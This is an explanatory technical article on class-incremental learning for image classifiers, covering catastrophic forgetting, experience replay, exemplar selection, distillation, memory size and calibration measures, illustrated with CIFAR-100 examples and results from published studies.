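# Experience replay, catastrophic forgetting and overconfidence in class-incremental learning

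## What is class-incremental learning, and why do networks forget old classes?

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns groups of new classes one after another and, after each group, must sort inputs among all the classes seen so far. The learner usually cannot keep all the data and retrain. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives several possible reasons, including limited storage, privacy laws that forbid keeping old data, and the cost of training from scratch. A neural network trained only on new classes loses most of its accuracy on the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

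The usual test bed is CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes such as bus, apple and oak tree. Every class has 500 training images and 100 test images. In a common version of the problem, researchers shuffle the classes and split them into ten tasks of ten classes each. The network trains on the 5,000 images of task 1 for as many passes as the researchers like. They then replace those images with the 5,000 images of task 2, and so on up to task 10. After each task, they test the network on every class so far, using 1,000 images from 10 classes after task 1 and 10,000 images from 100 classes at the end.

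In *Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) formally define the goal as a classifier that, after task $b$, makes as few errors as possible on images from all of tasks 1 to $b$. During task $b$, however, it receives training data from that task only. Nearly all the difficulty comes from this mismatch between training and test data.

In an easier setting, which *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) calls task-incremental learning, the network receives the task number with each test image. It then chooses among ten classes instead of a hundred and never has to distinguish classes from different tasks.

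Finetuning, which means training on each task in turn without storing anything, fails almost completely in the class-incremental setting. When Masana and colleagues finetuned ResNet-32, a small image network, on the ten-task split, accuracy fell from 80.7% after task 1 to 7.9% after task 10. A network that got every image of the newest ten classes right and every other image wrong would score 10%.

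*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that simple networks drastically forgot one set of data after even a little training on another. The networks had enough capacity for both sets, since the same network can learn both well if the examples are interleaved. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable circumstances. Some researchers in the 1980s had hoped it would be mild, and Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones.

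### What one training step does to an old class

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a feature vector $h$, which is a list of numbers. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes a raw score for the class, the logit $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

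$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. The network can therefore misclassify an image of an old class even if that class's logit has not changed, because the logits of the new classes have risen above it.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the image's true class $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to a logit is $p_c - 1$ for the true class and $p_c$ for every other class. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a step raises the logit of the true class and lowers all the others. *DLER* (2026) derives the same rule for the final layer's weights and describes the result as a competition between classes.

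Suppose that oak trees came in task 1 and maple trees arrive in task 6. The network sees a maple and gives it probability 0.3 of being an oak and 0.2 of being a maple, with the remaining 0.5 spread over other classes. The step pushes the maple logit up with strength 0.8 and the oak logit down with strength 0.3. That is right for this image. The trouble is that the weights are shared by all images. For a different image with features $h'$, the change in the final layer moves the logit of class $c$ by

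$$\Delta z_c = -\eta\,(p_c - y_c)\,(h \cdot h' + 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class of the training image and 0 otherwise. In many networks the features are never negative, so $h \cdot h'$ is never negative either. The step on a maple then lowers the oak logit on real oaks as well, and raises the maple logit on them. It does so most strongly where the two images have similar features, which is exactly where the classes are easiest to confuse.

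In joint training, where the data of all tasks are available at once, an oak image would soon appear and raise the oak logit again. In task 6, every image belongs to a new class, so training raises the new-class logits and lowers the old-class logits until the network hardly ever predicts an old class.

The gradient also changes the features in the backbone. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed this in a simplified model where each feature is a direction in the network's internal space and each class's score is computed from the directions relevant to that class. They proved that training on a new task adds a term to the update that pushes features away from the weight vectors of old classes, as long as the new images activate those features. With cross-entropy, the strength of this push depends on the probability $p_c$ that the network still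 gives to the old class. The push is strong when a new maple image looks like an oak from an old class, and close to zero once the network gives old classes almost no probability. This damage should therefore be limited where old and new classes are easy to tell apart.

A feature can also decay because the new task doesn't need it. In a simulation where each task had its own readout, Masip and colleagues varied how useful the old features were for the new task. Forgetting, on a scale where 1 is total loss, was 0.21 when the two tasks shared all features and used them in the same way, and 0.33 when they used them in opposite ways. It was highest, at 0.36, when the new images activated the old features but the new labels were unrelated to them.

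Their evidence from a real network is weaker. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, in five tasks of two classes. The match between old features and the classifier weights applied to them decayed more gradually with one classifier for all classes than with a separate classifier per task, although the theory adds the suppressive term only in the shared case. Features did overlap more with one another when the classifier was shared. That term is present in the theory, but this experiment does not show that it is the main cause of forgetting.

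The survey by Masana and colleagues includes baselines that directly block some of the damage to old classes. One variant of finetuning computes the softmax over only the current task's classes, so no gradient pushes old logits down. This raises final accuracy from 7.9% to 10.1%. The survey calls this a much stronger baseline, which is true in relative terms, but the network is still only about as accurate as one that knows just the newest ten classes. Another variant prevents drift entirely by freezing the backbone after task 1 and leaving old output weights unchanged. Its final accuracy is 14.4%, because features learned from ten classes work poorly for the other ninety.

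### Boundaries between classes that never meet

A second source of error would remain even if the network kept all its old knowledge. In task 1, the network has to tell oaks from nine other classes, perhaps including buses and apples, and "green and branching" may be enough to do so. The same description may be enough to tell maples from the nine other classes in task 6. Because no training batch contains both oaks and maples, nothing in the loss pushes the network to learn how they differ.

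Learning without Forgetting uses distillation, training the network to reproduce the outputs of its own earlier version. In the experiments of Masana and colleagues, it averaged 76.6% accuracy after ten tasks when the network was told which task each image came from, and 30.2% when it was not. So of the images it could place correctly among ten classes, it placed only about two in five correctly among a hundred. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a hundred-way choice is harder for any classifier, and some comes from a preference for the newest classes caused by class imbalance in the training data. Finetuning with a softmax over only the current task's classes scored 38.3% with the task known and 10.1% without, so Learning without Forgetting doubled accuracy within tasks but still misclassified about seven images in ten when the task was unknown.

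Some papers distinguish confusion between tasks from forgetting. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2021) separates the decay of an old task's features from "inter-phase confusion", in which the features of different tasks overlap. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) defines a model that is optimal in that it forgets nothing, and points out that such a model can tell apart the classes within each task and still confuse the tasks.

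*Continual Learning* (2020) goes further and offers a proof that some methods cannot solve the problem. A learner that keeps only the trained weights and the old training criterion, with no model of what the old images looked like, cannot work out where the boundary between an old class and a new one should run. The boundary may well exist, but the learner has points on only one side of it.

Taken literally, this argument implies lower accuracy than some methods reach. Learning without Forgetting stores no images, yet its 30.2% is well above what a network that recognized no old classes could reach. Networks that start with good features avoid most of the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues report 83.4% on the same ten-task split for L2P, which also stores no images but builds on a large vision transformer already trained on ImageNet-21K, a far bigger image collection. Such a network already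 has features that separate oaks from maples. The argument applies when the network must learn its features from the task sequence itself, as in most of the experiments on replay.

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, tested whether seeing data together matters even when every chunk of data contains all the classes. They split CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet at random into four such chunks and trained a network on one chunk after another. To rule out forgetting, they kept a frozen copy of the network after each chunk, joined the features of all the copies, and trained a new linear classifier on those features using all the data. This ensemble did better than plain sequential training, which shows that forgetting had hurt performance. A network trained at each stage on all the data so far did better still.

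Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to co-observation, their term for the benefit of training on different data at the same time. In their example, one task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in clean images, and the other was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. They then tested the networks on telling odd from even in noisy images, a combination that neither task contains. Networks trained on both tasks together did better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble had forgotten nothing from either task.

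The ensemble only approximates a single network that forgets nothing, because its separate copies cannot merge what they learned. Hess and colleagues tested how much this mattered and judged the effect minor. Because the chunks are random, the experiment does not measure the oak-and-maple problem, for which they credit earlier work on class-incremental learning. It shows that learning from data in separate chunks hurts performance even in the mildest case. It is reasonable to expect a larger effect when whole classes are kept apart, though their results do not measure it.

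### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the network has trained up to task $k$, with all classes so far as possible answers. With tasks of equal size, accuracy on all classes after task $k$ is the mean over tasks:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

The value after the last task, $A_{10}$ in the running example, is the final accuracy. Many papers also report the mean of $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_{10}$. The mean is nearly always higher because it includes the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse.

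Final accuracy can be much lower than the stage average. For finetuning, Zhou and colleagues report a final accuracy of 9.09% and a stage average of 26.25%. A hypothetical network that classifies only the newest ten classes correctly would score 100% after task 1, 50% after task 2, 33% after task 3 and so on, for a stage average of 29.3% over ten tasks. A stage average in the high twenties can therefore come from a network that has forgotten every task except the latest.

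Papers use "average accuracy" for two different measures. Zhou and colleagues use it for the average over stages. Masana and colleagues use it for $A_k$, the average over tasks at one moment, as do Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. The Zhou and Masana surveys both tested simple replay, which mixes stored old examples into the training data, with 2,000 stored images on the same split and the same type of network. Masana and colleagues report an "average accuracy" of 37.9%, and Zhou and colleagues report 59.31%. The figure from Zhou and colleagues that is comparable to 37.9% is their final accuracy, 41.01%.

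Papers may report the same metric, defined the same way, for different problems. Some put 50 classes in the first task and split the other 50 among later tasks, which gives the network a much better start. Others change the order of the classes or the number of stored images. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) warns that such choices make direct comparison hard even between studies that use the same dataset. It is safe to compare numbers from different papers only after checking the split, the number of stored images and the type of average.

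Measures of forgetting vary as well. Take a task on which accuracy was 0.7 when the network first learned it, and then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as three more tasks went by. Chaudhry and colleagues subtract the current accuracy from the best earlier one and get 0.3. An older measure subtracts it from the first value and gets 0.2. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, work with single classes and divide the loss by the starting accuracy:

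$$F_c = \frac{A_c^{\text{init}} - A_c^{\text{now}}}{A_c^{\text{init}}}$$

This gives 0.29 for a class with the same history. A value of 1 means the network no longer recognises the class at all, and a negative value means it has improved on that class.

Measuring forgetting separately for each class is useful because averages hide large differences between classes. Tamajo and colleagues trained networks with replay and stored the same number of images for every old class. In 12% of the steps from one task to the next, the network forgot much of the worst-hit class but scored slightly higher on the best-preserved class than when it first learned it.

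Masana and colleagues object to using any forgetting measure in this setting, and use average accuracy as their main metric instead. After task 1, a network has to tell an oak from nine other classes, and after task 10, from ninety-nine. Its accuracy on oaks would drop somewhat even if it had lost nothing, and forgetting measures include that drop. Forgetting scores are still useful for ranking classes within one experiment, because all the old classes have to be told apart from the same growing set of classes.

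### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy leaves out how sure the network was of its answers. The network's prediction is the class with the highest softmax probability, and that probability is its confidence:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c p_c, \qquad \hat{p} = \max_c p_c$$

With $K$ classes, the confidence can never be lower than $1/K$, so in the running example the minimum falls from 10% after task 1 to 1% after task 10.

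Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *MT-CC* (2026), which deals with calibration in class-incremental learning, uses the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

A calibrated model is correct on 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8. A model that is correct less often is overconfident, and one that is correct more often is underconfident.

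Real test sets are finite, so researchers estimate the mismatch by grouping predictions. They sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the share of predictions in the bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

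*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used 15 bins.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. On 60 of them, its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.70, a gap of 25 points. On the other 40, its confidence is 0.55 and its accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is $0.6 \times 25 + 0.4 \times 5 = 17$ points. This equals the difference between the model's average confidence (79%) and its overall accuracy (62%) because the model is overconfident in both groups.

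The ECE formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so a model that is underconfident by 17 points gets the same ECE as one that is overconfident by 17 points. A bigger problem for class-incremental learning is that each bin combines predictions on old and new classes before the gap is computed. Suppose a bin holds 50 images of old classes and 50 of new ones, all with confidence 0.75, and the model is right on 60% of the old images and 90% of the new ones. Accuracy in the bin is 75%, so the gap is zero and the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the model is overconfident by 15 points on old classes and underconfident by 15 points on new ones. Only computing ECE separately for old and new classes would reveal both errors.

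## How does replaying stored examples limit forgetting, and how many are needed?

Networks forget old classes largely because the training data for a new task contains no old images, which are needed to push the old logits back up and to teach the network to distinguish old classes from similar new ones. Experience replay (ER) stores a small set of old images, called exemplars, and mixes them into the training on each new task. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the memory might hold 2,000 of the 50,000 training images.

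### One training step with replay

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe the method as a short loop:

1. Draw a batch $B$ of images from the current task.
2. Draw a batch $B_M$ at random from the memory.
3. Take one gradient step on the combined loss of both batches.
4. Update the memory with images from $B$.

The combined loss is

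$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell(x,y) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B_M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_M}\ell(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of replay. Chaudhry and colleagues used ten images in each batch and averaged the two gradients, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$.

Many methods instead pool the new data and the exemplars and draw ordinary batches from the pool, so the exemplars' average share of a batch equals their share of the pool. In task 10 of the running example, the pool holds 5,000 new images and 2,000 exemplars of 90 old classes. Each new class has 500 images and each old class about 22, so a new class appears about 22 times as often as an old one. Reserving half of each batch for exemplars cuts this ratio to 9, but the network still favors the newest classes.

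Adding a stored oak to the earlier step on a maple in task 6 shows how a replayed image opposes forgetting. The maple lowered the oak logit with strength 0.3 and raised the maple logit with strength 0.8. If the network gives the stored oak probability 0.4 of being an oak and 0.3 of being a maple, the stored image raises the oak logit with strength 0.6 and lowers the maple logit with strength 0.3.

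How far each push carries over to a third image, say an oak from the test set, depends on the factor $h \cdot h' + 1$, which is larger for images with similar features. Suppose it is 3 for the stored oak and 2 for the maple. The logits of the test oak then change as follows, in units of the step size:

| Images in the step | Oak logit | Maple logit | Oak minus maple |
|---|---|---|---|
| New maple only | −0.6 | +1.6 | −2.2 |
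| Stored oak only | +1.8 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Both | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Without replay, the test oak moves towards the wrong class, but with replay it moves slightly towards the right one. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability that the network gives to the right class, so if later maples lower that probability for the stored oak, the next replay of that oak produces a stronger correction.

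However, the push nearly disappears once the network gives the stored image a probability near 1 of being an oak, even if it still misclassifies other oaks. Networks do memorise small sets of stored examples in this way.

Replay also helps the network learn boundaries between classes that would otherwise never appear in the same training step. With 50 old classes in a balanced memory and ten exemplars per step, a stored oak appears in about 18% of steps. One pass over task 6 takes 500 steps of ten new images each, so the network trains on oaks alongside new classes in about 90 steps per pass.

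Other methods use the exemplars only to check the new gradient. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) and its faster variant A-GEM compute the gradient $g$ on new data and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on exemplars. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} \geq 0$, a small step along $g$ does not raise the loss on the exemplars, and A-GEM takes the step unchanged. Otherwise it removes the component of $g$ that points against $g_{\text{ref}}$. This prevents steps that would raise the exemplar loss but, unlike replay, does not actively train the model on the old classes.

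### Filling the memory from a stream

Chaudhry and colleagues tested several rules for step 4. With the most common one, reservoir sampling, the learner doesn't need to know how long the stream is or where one task ends and the next begins. The first $M$ images fill the memory's $M$ slots. For each later image, the $n$-th in the stream, the learner draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is at most $M$, the new image replaces the exemplar in the slot with that number. Otherwise the learner discards the image.

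This keeps a uniform random sample of everything so far. The $n$-th image enters with probability $M/n$. Assume that before it arrived, each earlier image was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$. The newcomer evicts any particular exemplar with probability $1/n$, so each exemplar survives with probability $(n-1)/n$, and

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}$$

Old and new images therefore have equal chances of being in the memory, and by induction this holds at every point in the stream.

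A uniform sample of images may miss some classes. Chaudhry and colleagues ran one test with 85 memory slots for 85 classes of 500 images each. A uniform sample would then hold one exemplar per class on average, but it would miss any given class with probability $(1 - 1/85)^{85}$, or about 37%. The researchers found that reservoir sampling, which draws such a sample, often lost early classes when the memory was this small. A ring buffer avoids the problem by giving each class its own slots and overwriting that class's oldest image, but slots for future classes stay empty early in training. Their hybrid rule starts with reservoir sampling and switches to a balanced scheme once some class is down to its last exemplar. It did at least as well as the alternatives throughout training.

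### What plain replay achieves

Replay was an old idea by 2019, when Chaudhry and colleagues gave clear evidence that training directly on a tiny memory can work. Many researchers had doubted this, and GEM's inventors had written that it would obviously overfit to the stored examples. Chaudhry and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into tasks of five classes, set three tasks aside for tuning, and trained a small network once through the other 17. Finetuning without a memory ended at 40.6% accuracy. With one image per class in a ring buffer, replay reached 56.2% and A-GEM 54.9%. With 13 images per class, replay from a reservoir reached 68.5% and A-GEM 63.1%.

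Storing one image per class gave similar gains on three other benchmarks, from about 9 points on bird species to nearly 17 on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. Training on CIFAR-100 with replay took only 116 seconds, compared with 87 for finetuning and 230 for A-GEM.

Joint training scored 68.3% in the same comparison, but it was probably a weak reference point because it used every image only once, whereas replay trained on its exemplars repeatedly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 13 images per class eliminated forgetting. On the bird dataset, replay with ten images per class scored 76.5% and joint training only 65.6%.

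More importantly, the network received the task number with each test image, so it only had to choose among five classes. Storing one example per class helps much more when the network knows the task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) split the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks and gave replay a memory of 200 images, an average of one per class. Replay raised accuracy from 18.3% to 38.2% when the network knew the task, but only from 7.9% to 8.5% when it had to choose among all 200 classes.

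Larger memories help in the class-incremental setting too. On CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, finetuning ended at 19.6% accuracy, which is what a network gets by recognising only the newest two classes. Replay reached 44.8% with 200 exemplars, 57.7% with 500, and 82.5% with 5,120, about a tenth of the training set. Joint training reached 92.2%. GEM and A-GEM, which use exemplars only to check that the loss on them doesn't rise, scored 25.5% and 20.0% with 200 exemplars, and neither got past 27% with 5,120. In class-incremental learning, then, training to lower the exemplar loss works much better than only keeping it from rising.

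On the ten-task CIFAR-100 split, Masana and colleagues found that replaying 2,000 stored examples raised the accuracy of plain finetuning from 7.9% to 37.9%. Finetuning with replay also beat several more elaborate methods in some settings.

### Choosing which images to keep

If the learner can look through a whole task before filling the memory, it can choose exemplars deliberately. The best-known rule, herding, comes from Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, an influential early method for class-incremental learning. Herding computes the average feature vector $\mu$ of all training images of a class and then picks exemplars one at a time. The $k$-th exemplar is the image that brings the average of the chosen features closest to $\mu$:

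$$p_k = \arg\min_{x}\left\|\mu - \frac{1}{k}\Bigl[\varphi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Bigr]\right\|$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. Suppose that five images have the one-dimensional features 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, with mean 4. Herding picks the 4 first. It then picks the 5, which brings the average to 4.5, and then the 2, which brings it to 3.67, because these choices keep the average closest to 4. The order matters because the learner has to keep fewer exemplars per class as classes accumulate, and by then it no longer has the full class data to choose from again. To go from three exemplars to two, it drops the last one picked, which leaves the 4 and the 5, whose average is still close to the mean.

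iCaRL has a particular use for these averages, because it classifies an image by finding the class whose exemplars have the nearest mean feature. With 2,000 exemplars on ten-class tasks, this scored 64.1% averaged over stages. Using the true class means, which requires all the old data, scored 64.5%. So the herded exemplars stood in for the whole class almost perfectly for this purpose.

For ordinary replay, the advantage over random choice is small. Masana and colleagues compared several rules with 2,000 exemplars, and after ten tasks on CIFAR-100 the final accuracies were:

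| Rule | Finetuning with exemplars | BiC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| Herding | 36.5% | 42.9% |
| Most uncertain images | 21.8% | 29.3% |
| Least uncertain images | 29.0% | 34.7% |

BiC is a replay method that also corrects the bias toward new classes. The 0.6-point difference between random selection and herding in plain finetuning means little, because the survey elsewhere reports 37.9% for what appears to be the same herding setup. The 3-point difference for BiC may be real.

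In this test, storing uncertain images scored 15 points lower than choosing at random, although images near a class boundary ought to define it best, and Zhou and colleagues describe such "hard" exemplars as a way to improve generalisation. Storing the easiest images also did much worse. With about 20 images per class, typical and varied examples seem to matter more than difficult ones.

### Storing the network's old outputs

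An exemplar's label identifies only the correct class. Distillation adds the old network's full output as a target. Before iCaRL trains on a new task, it runs the current network on all the new images and exemplars and records the scores for the old classes. During training, the loss compares the new-class scores with the true labels and the old-class scores with the recorded ones. For example, if the old network gave a stored image of an oak a score of 0.9 for the oak class, the target for that score remains 0.9.

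Rebuffi and colleagues switched these parts on and off. All versions in the table trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100, with up to 2,000 exemplars where they used any, and the figures are averages over stages:

| Version | 2 classes per task | 10 classes per task | 50 classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, no exemplars | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |
| Exemplars, no distillation | 57.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
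| Exemplars and distillation | 36.6% | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| Exemplars and nearest-mean classifier | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
| All three (iCaRL) | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |

When tasks are small, exemplars prevent most of the forgetting. With fifty tasks of two classes each, accuracy collapses under distillation alone, and adding distillation to exemplars lowers accuracy by 20 points unless the nearest-mean classifier compensates. With two large tasks, adding distillation raises accuracy by nearly 7 points. A plausible reason is that each round of distillation copies the previous network's errors, and fifty tasks require many more rounds than two.

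Masana and colleagues got a worse result on ten tasks when they combined distillation with exemplars. Learning without Forgetting, which uses distillation alone, ended at 30.2%, and adding 2,000 exemplars raised it only to 30.8%. Exemplars without distillation reached 37.9%. The two studies used different loss functions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to add this kind of distillation to replay by default.

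Dark Experience Replay uses old outputs differently. The name refers to "dark knowledge", a term for the information in a network's scores for the wrong classes. When an image enters the memory, the learner stores the logits $z$ that the network gave it at that moment. Later it trains the network to reproduce them:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim M}\,\|z - h_\theta(x)\|_2^2$$

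Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on new data, $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector of current logits, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Buzzega and colleagues compare logits rather than probabilities because the softmax discards information, such as a constant added to every logit.

In ordinary replay, the gradient shrinks once the network predicts an exemplar's label with high confidence. By contrast, the squared error on stored logits continues to penalise any change in any class's logit. It also constrains how strongly the network associates an oak with a bus or an apple, which a label does not specify. The extra storage is small, at ten numbers per 3,072-number image in CIFAR-10.

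Because the images come from a reservoir, their logits date from many points during training, whereas iCaRL always takes its targets from the network at the end of the previous task. This removes the need for task boundaries, but some logits date from just after a sudden change of task, when the network was still strongly biased towards earlier classes. A variant called Dark Experience Replay++ therefore adds a cross-entropy loss on the exemplars' true labels.

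On CIFAR-10, the final class-incremental accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Exemplars | Plain replay | Dark Experience Replay | Dark Experience Replay++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| 500 | 57.7% | 70.5% | 72.7% |
| 5,120 | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.2% |

Storing logits raises accuracy by 17 points when the memory is tiny and by about 1 point when it holds a tenth of the data. Buzzega and colleagues trained new networks on only the final memory to test whether the stored pairs carry more information. The memory with logits produced the most accurate networks, and the advantage was clearest for small memories. Replay still falls well short of joint training on Tiny ImageNet. With 5,120 exemplars for 200 classes, Dark Experience Replay++ reached 39.0% and plain replay 27.4%, compared with 60.0% for joint training.

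### How large the memory needs to be

A memory can have a fixed total size or a fixed number of exemplars per class. With 10 new classes per task, a fixed memory of 2,000 images holds 200 exemplars per class after task 1, 40 after task 5 and 20 after task 10. A memory that keeps 20 exemplars per class starts at 200 images and grows to the same 2,000 after task 10. A fixed total limits storage, but the learner must discard images as new classes arrive and cannot recover them later.

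A fixed-size memory does better than a growing one on the ten-task split, especially early on. For finetuning with a fixed memory, Masana and colleagues report 65.7% accuracy after task 2 and 37.9% after task 10, against 49.9% and 34.6% with a growing memory. During task 10 the two memories are nearly the same size, with about 22 and 20 exemplars per old class. Most of the remaining 3-point gap probably comes from the earlier tasks, where the fixed memory protected old features better.

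More exemplars almost always help, but each one helps less than the one before. For BiC with a growing memory, going from 10 to 20 exemplars per class added 6.2 points of accuracy. Going from 20 to 40 added 4.8 points, so each extra image added less than half as much. Other methods gained similar amounts or less. Masana and colleagues chose 20 per class as a reasonable compromise, and this has become a common convention, but accuracy keeps improving beyond it. Several methods came close to joint training only with 160 exemplars per class, about a third of the data.

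Storing very few examples can be worse than storing none. With fewer than five exemplars per class, three replay methods did worse than finetuning with no exemplars and the old classes' output weights frozen. In the replay methods, the gradients from the few stored images were too weak and too uniform to protect the old classes' output weights while the model trained on new classes.

The number needed also depends on what the classes look like. The same survey split 1,000 people from a face dataset into 25 tasks and kept 5,000 images, or five per person at the end. Finetuning with these exemplars reached about 69% accuracy. On ImageNet, with 1,000 object classes also split into 25 tasks and 20 exemplars per class, the best method reached 32.4%. Photographs of one person presumably vary less than those of one kind of object, and features that distinguish some faces carry over to others.

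### When more replay makes new classes harder to learn

Replay takes up part of every training step, so it could slow the learning of the new task. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning under Varying Model Capacities* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) studies this in a model simple enough for exact formulas. Each task is a linear regression with its own true weight vector, $n$ noisy samples and $p$ parameters, and the learner replays $s$ samples from earlier tasks. When $p > n + s$, the model is overparameterised, so many weight vectors fit all the samples exactly, and training picks the one closest to the previous weights.

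They derive the error on the newest task after $T$ tasks. If all the tasks have the same true weights $w^*$, their formula reduces to

$$\lambda^T\|w^*\|^2 + (1-\lambda^T)\,\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{p-n-s-1}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p-n-s}{p}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with more samples. The second is the damage from fitting noise, and it explodes as $n+s$ approaches $p$. At that point the samples nearly determine the weights, so the model has to use extreme values to match every random error.

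Their simulated case has eight tasks, 1,000 new samples per task, 3,000 parameters, $\sigma = 0.02$ and a true weight vector of length 1. The formula gives an error of 0.040 without replay. The error is lowest, at 0.0014, with 1,000 replayed samples, and rises to 0.13 with 1,990, about three times the error without replay.

The harm from replaying very different tasks is probably larger than the theory's formulas imply, and the benefit of replaying similar ones smaller. The formulas have the form they would have if the replayed samples were fresh data from the newest task. In the underparameterised case, where samples outnumber parameters, the expression contains only noise, with no penalty for replaying data from a different task. But with one parameter and equal numbers of old and new samples, least squares gives an estimate about halfway between the two tasks' true values, which is a large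 error if the tasks differ.

Experiments on deep networks show that replay can hurt performance on new tasks. On Tiny ImageNet in 20 tasks, the error on the last task rose steadily from 1.01 without replay to 1.27 with the largest memory. When He and colleagues raised the memory from 2,000 to 10,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the current task fell in five of seven methods and rose in the other two. It fell from 84.6% to 80.2% for iCaRL and from 73.3% to 60.6% in the worst case. Among the ways of selecting examples, herding did the least harm. On CIFAR-10 with the largest memory, error on new tasks was 0.22 with herding, 0.38 with random selection and 0.61 with reservoir sampling, against about 0.20 without replay.

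It isn't clear that these networks suffer from the noise effect in the linear model. Competition between classes is a simpler explanation. A network that still recognizes oaks will sometimes label a new maple an oak, while a network that has forgotten oaks cannot make that mistake. Remembering old classes therefore brings some loss of accuracy on new ones. In experiments by Masana and colleagues and by Buzzega and colleagues, overall accuracy for plain replay kept rising as the memory grew, so within those sizes the gains on old classes outweighed the losses on new ones.

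### Stored features and generated images

Raw images take space, and sometimes the law or a contract forbids keeping them. One alternative is to store feature vectors. ResNet-32 turns a 3,072-byte CIFAR image into 64 numbers, which take 256 bytes at 32-bit precision, so the space for 2,000 images would hold 24,000 feature vectors, almost half the training set. But training changes the backbone, so by task 6 it may map an image from task 1 to a different feature vector than the one stored. Rebuffi and colleagues chose to store images for this reason. Zhou and colleagues note that methods which store features or low-quality copies of images need an extra step to adapt them, which complicates the algorithms.

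Generative replay stores no examples. The learner trains a second network to produce images of the old classes. For each new task, it mixes generated images with the new data and updates both the classifier and the generator on the mixture. According to Zhou and colleagues, this works well on simple datasets but fails on large, complex ones, because the quality of the generated images limits the classifier. The generator also forgets, so the method has to limit forgetting in both networks. Some researchers generate features instead, which is much easier than generating whole images. Others use diffusion models pretrained on large image collections. Zhou and colleagues consider it unfair to compare these with methods that start from scratch, since the generator brings in outside information.

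Unrelated outside images are a weaker substitute for stored examples. Masana and colleagues tested Deep Model Consolidation, which keeps no exemplars and distils old knowledge through unlabelled images from 300 other classes. Its final accuracy on the ten-task split was 25.9%, below the 30.2% of Learning without Forgetting, which uses only the new task's images.

### Pre-trained backbones need far fewer exemplars

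If the backbone is frozen, a feature vector stored in task 1 is still accurate in task 10, and forgetting can occur only in the final layer. Freezing is possible when the backbone comes from large-scale pre-training and already separates most classes.

In *An Efficient Replay for Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept only one exemplar per class, the average of the class's feature vectors from a frozen vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. They replayed these averages while training the final layer on a new task, and capped the size of the gradient from new data so that it could not overwhelm the averages. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, this reached a final accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 49.5% to 52.3% for three replay methods that kept 2,000 images.

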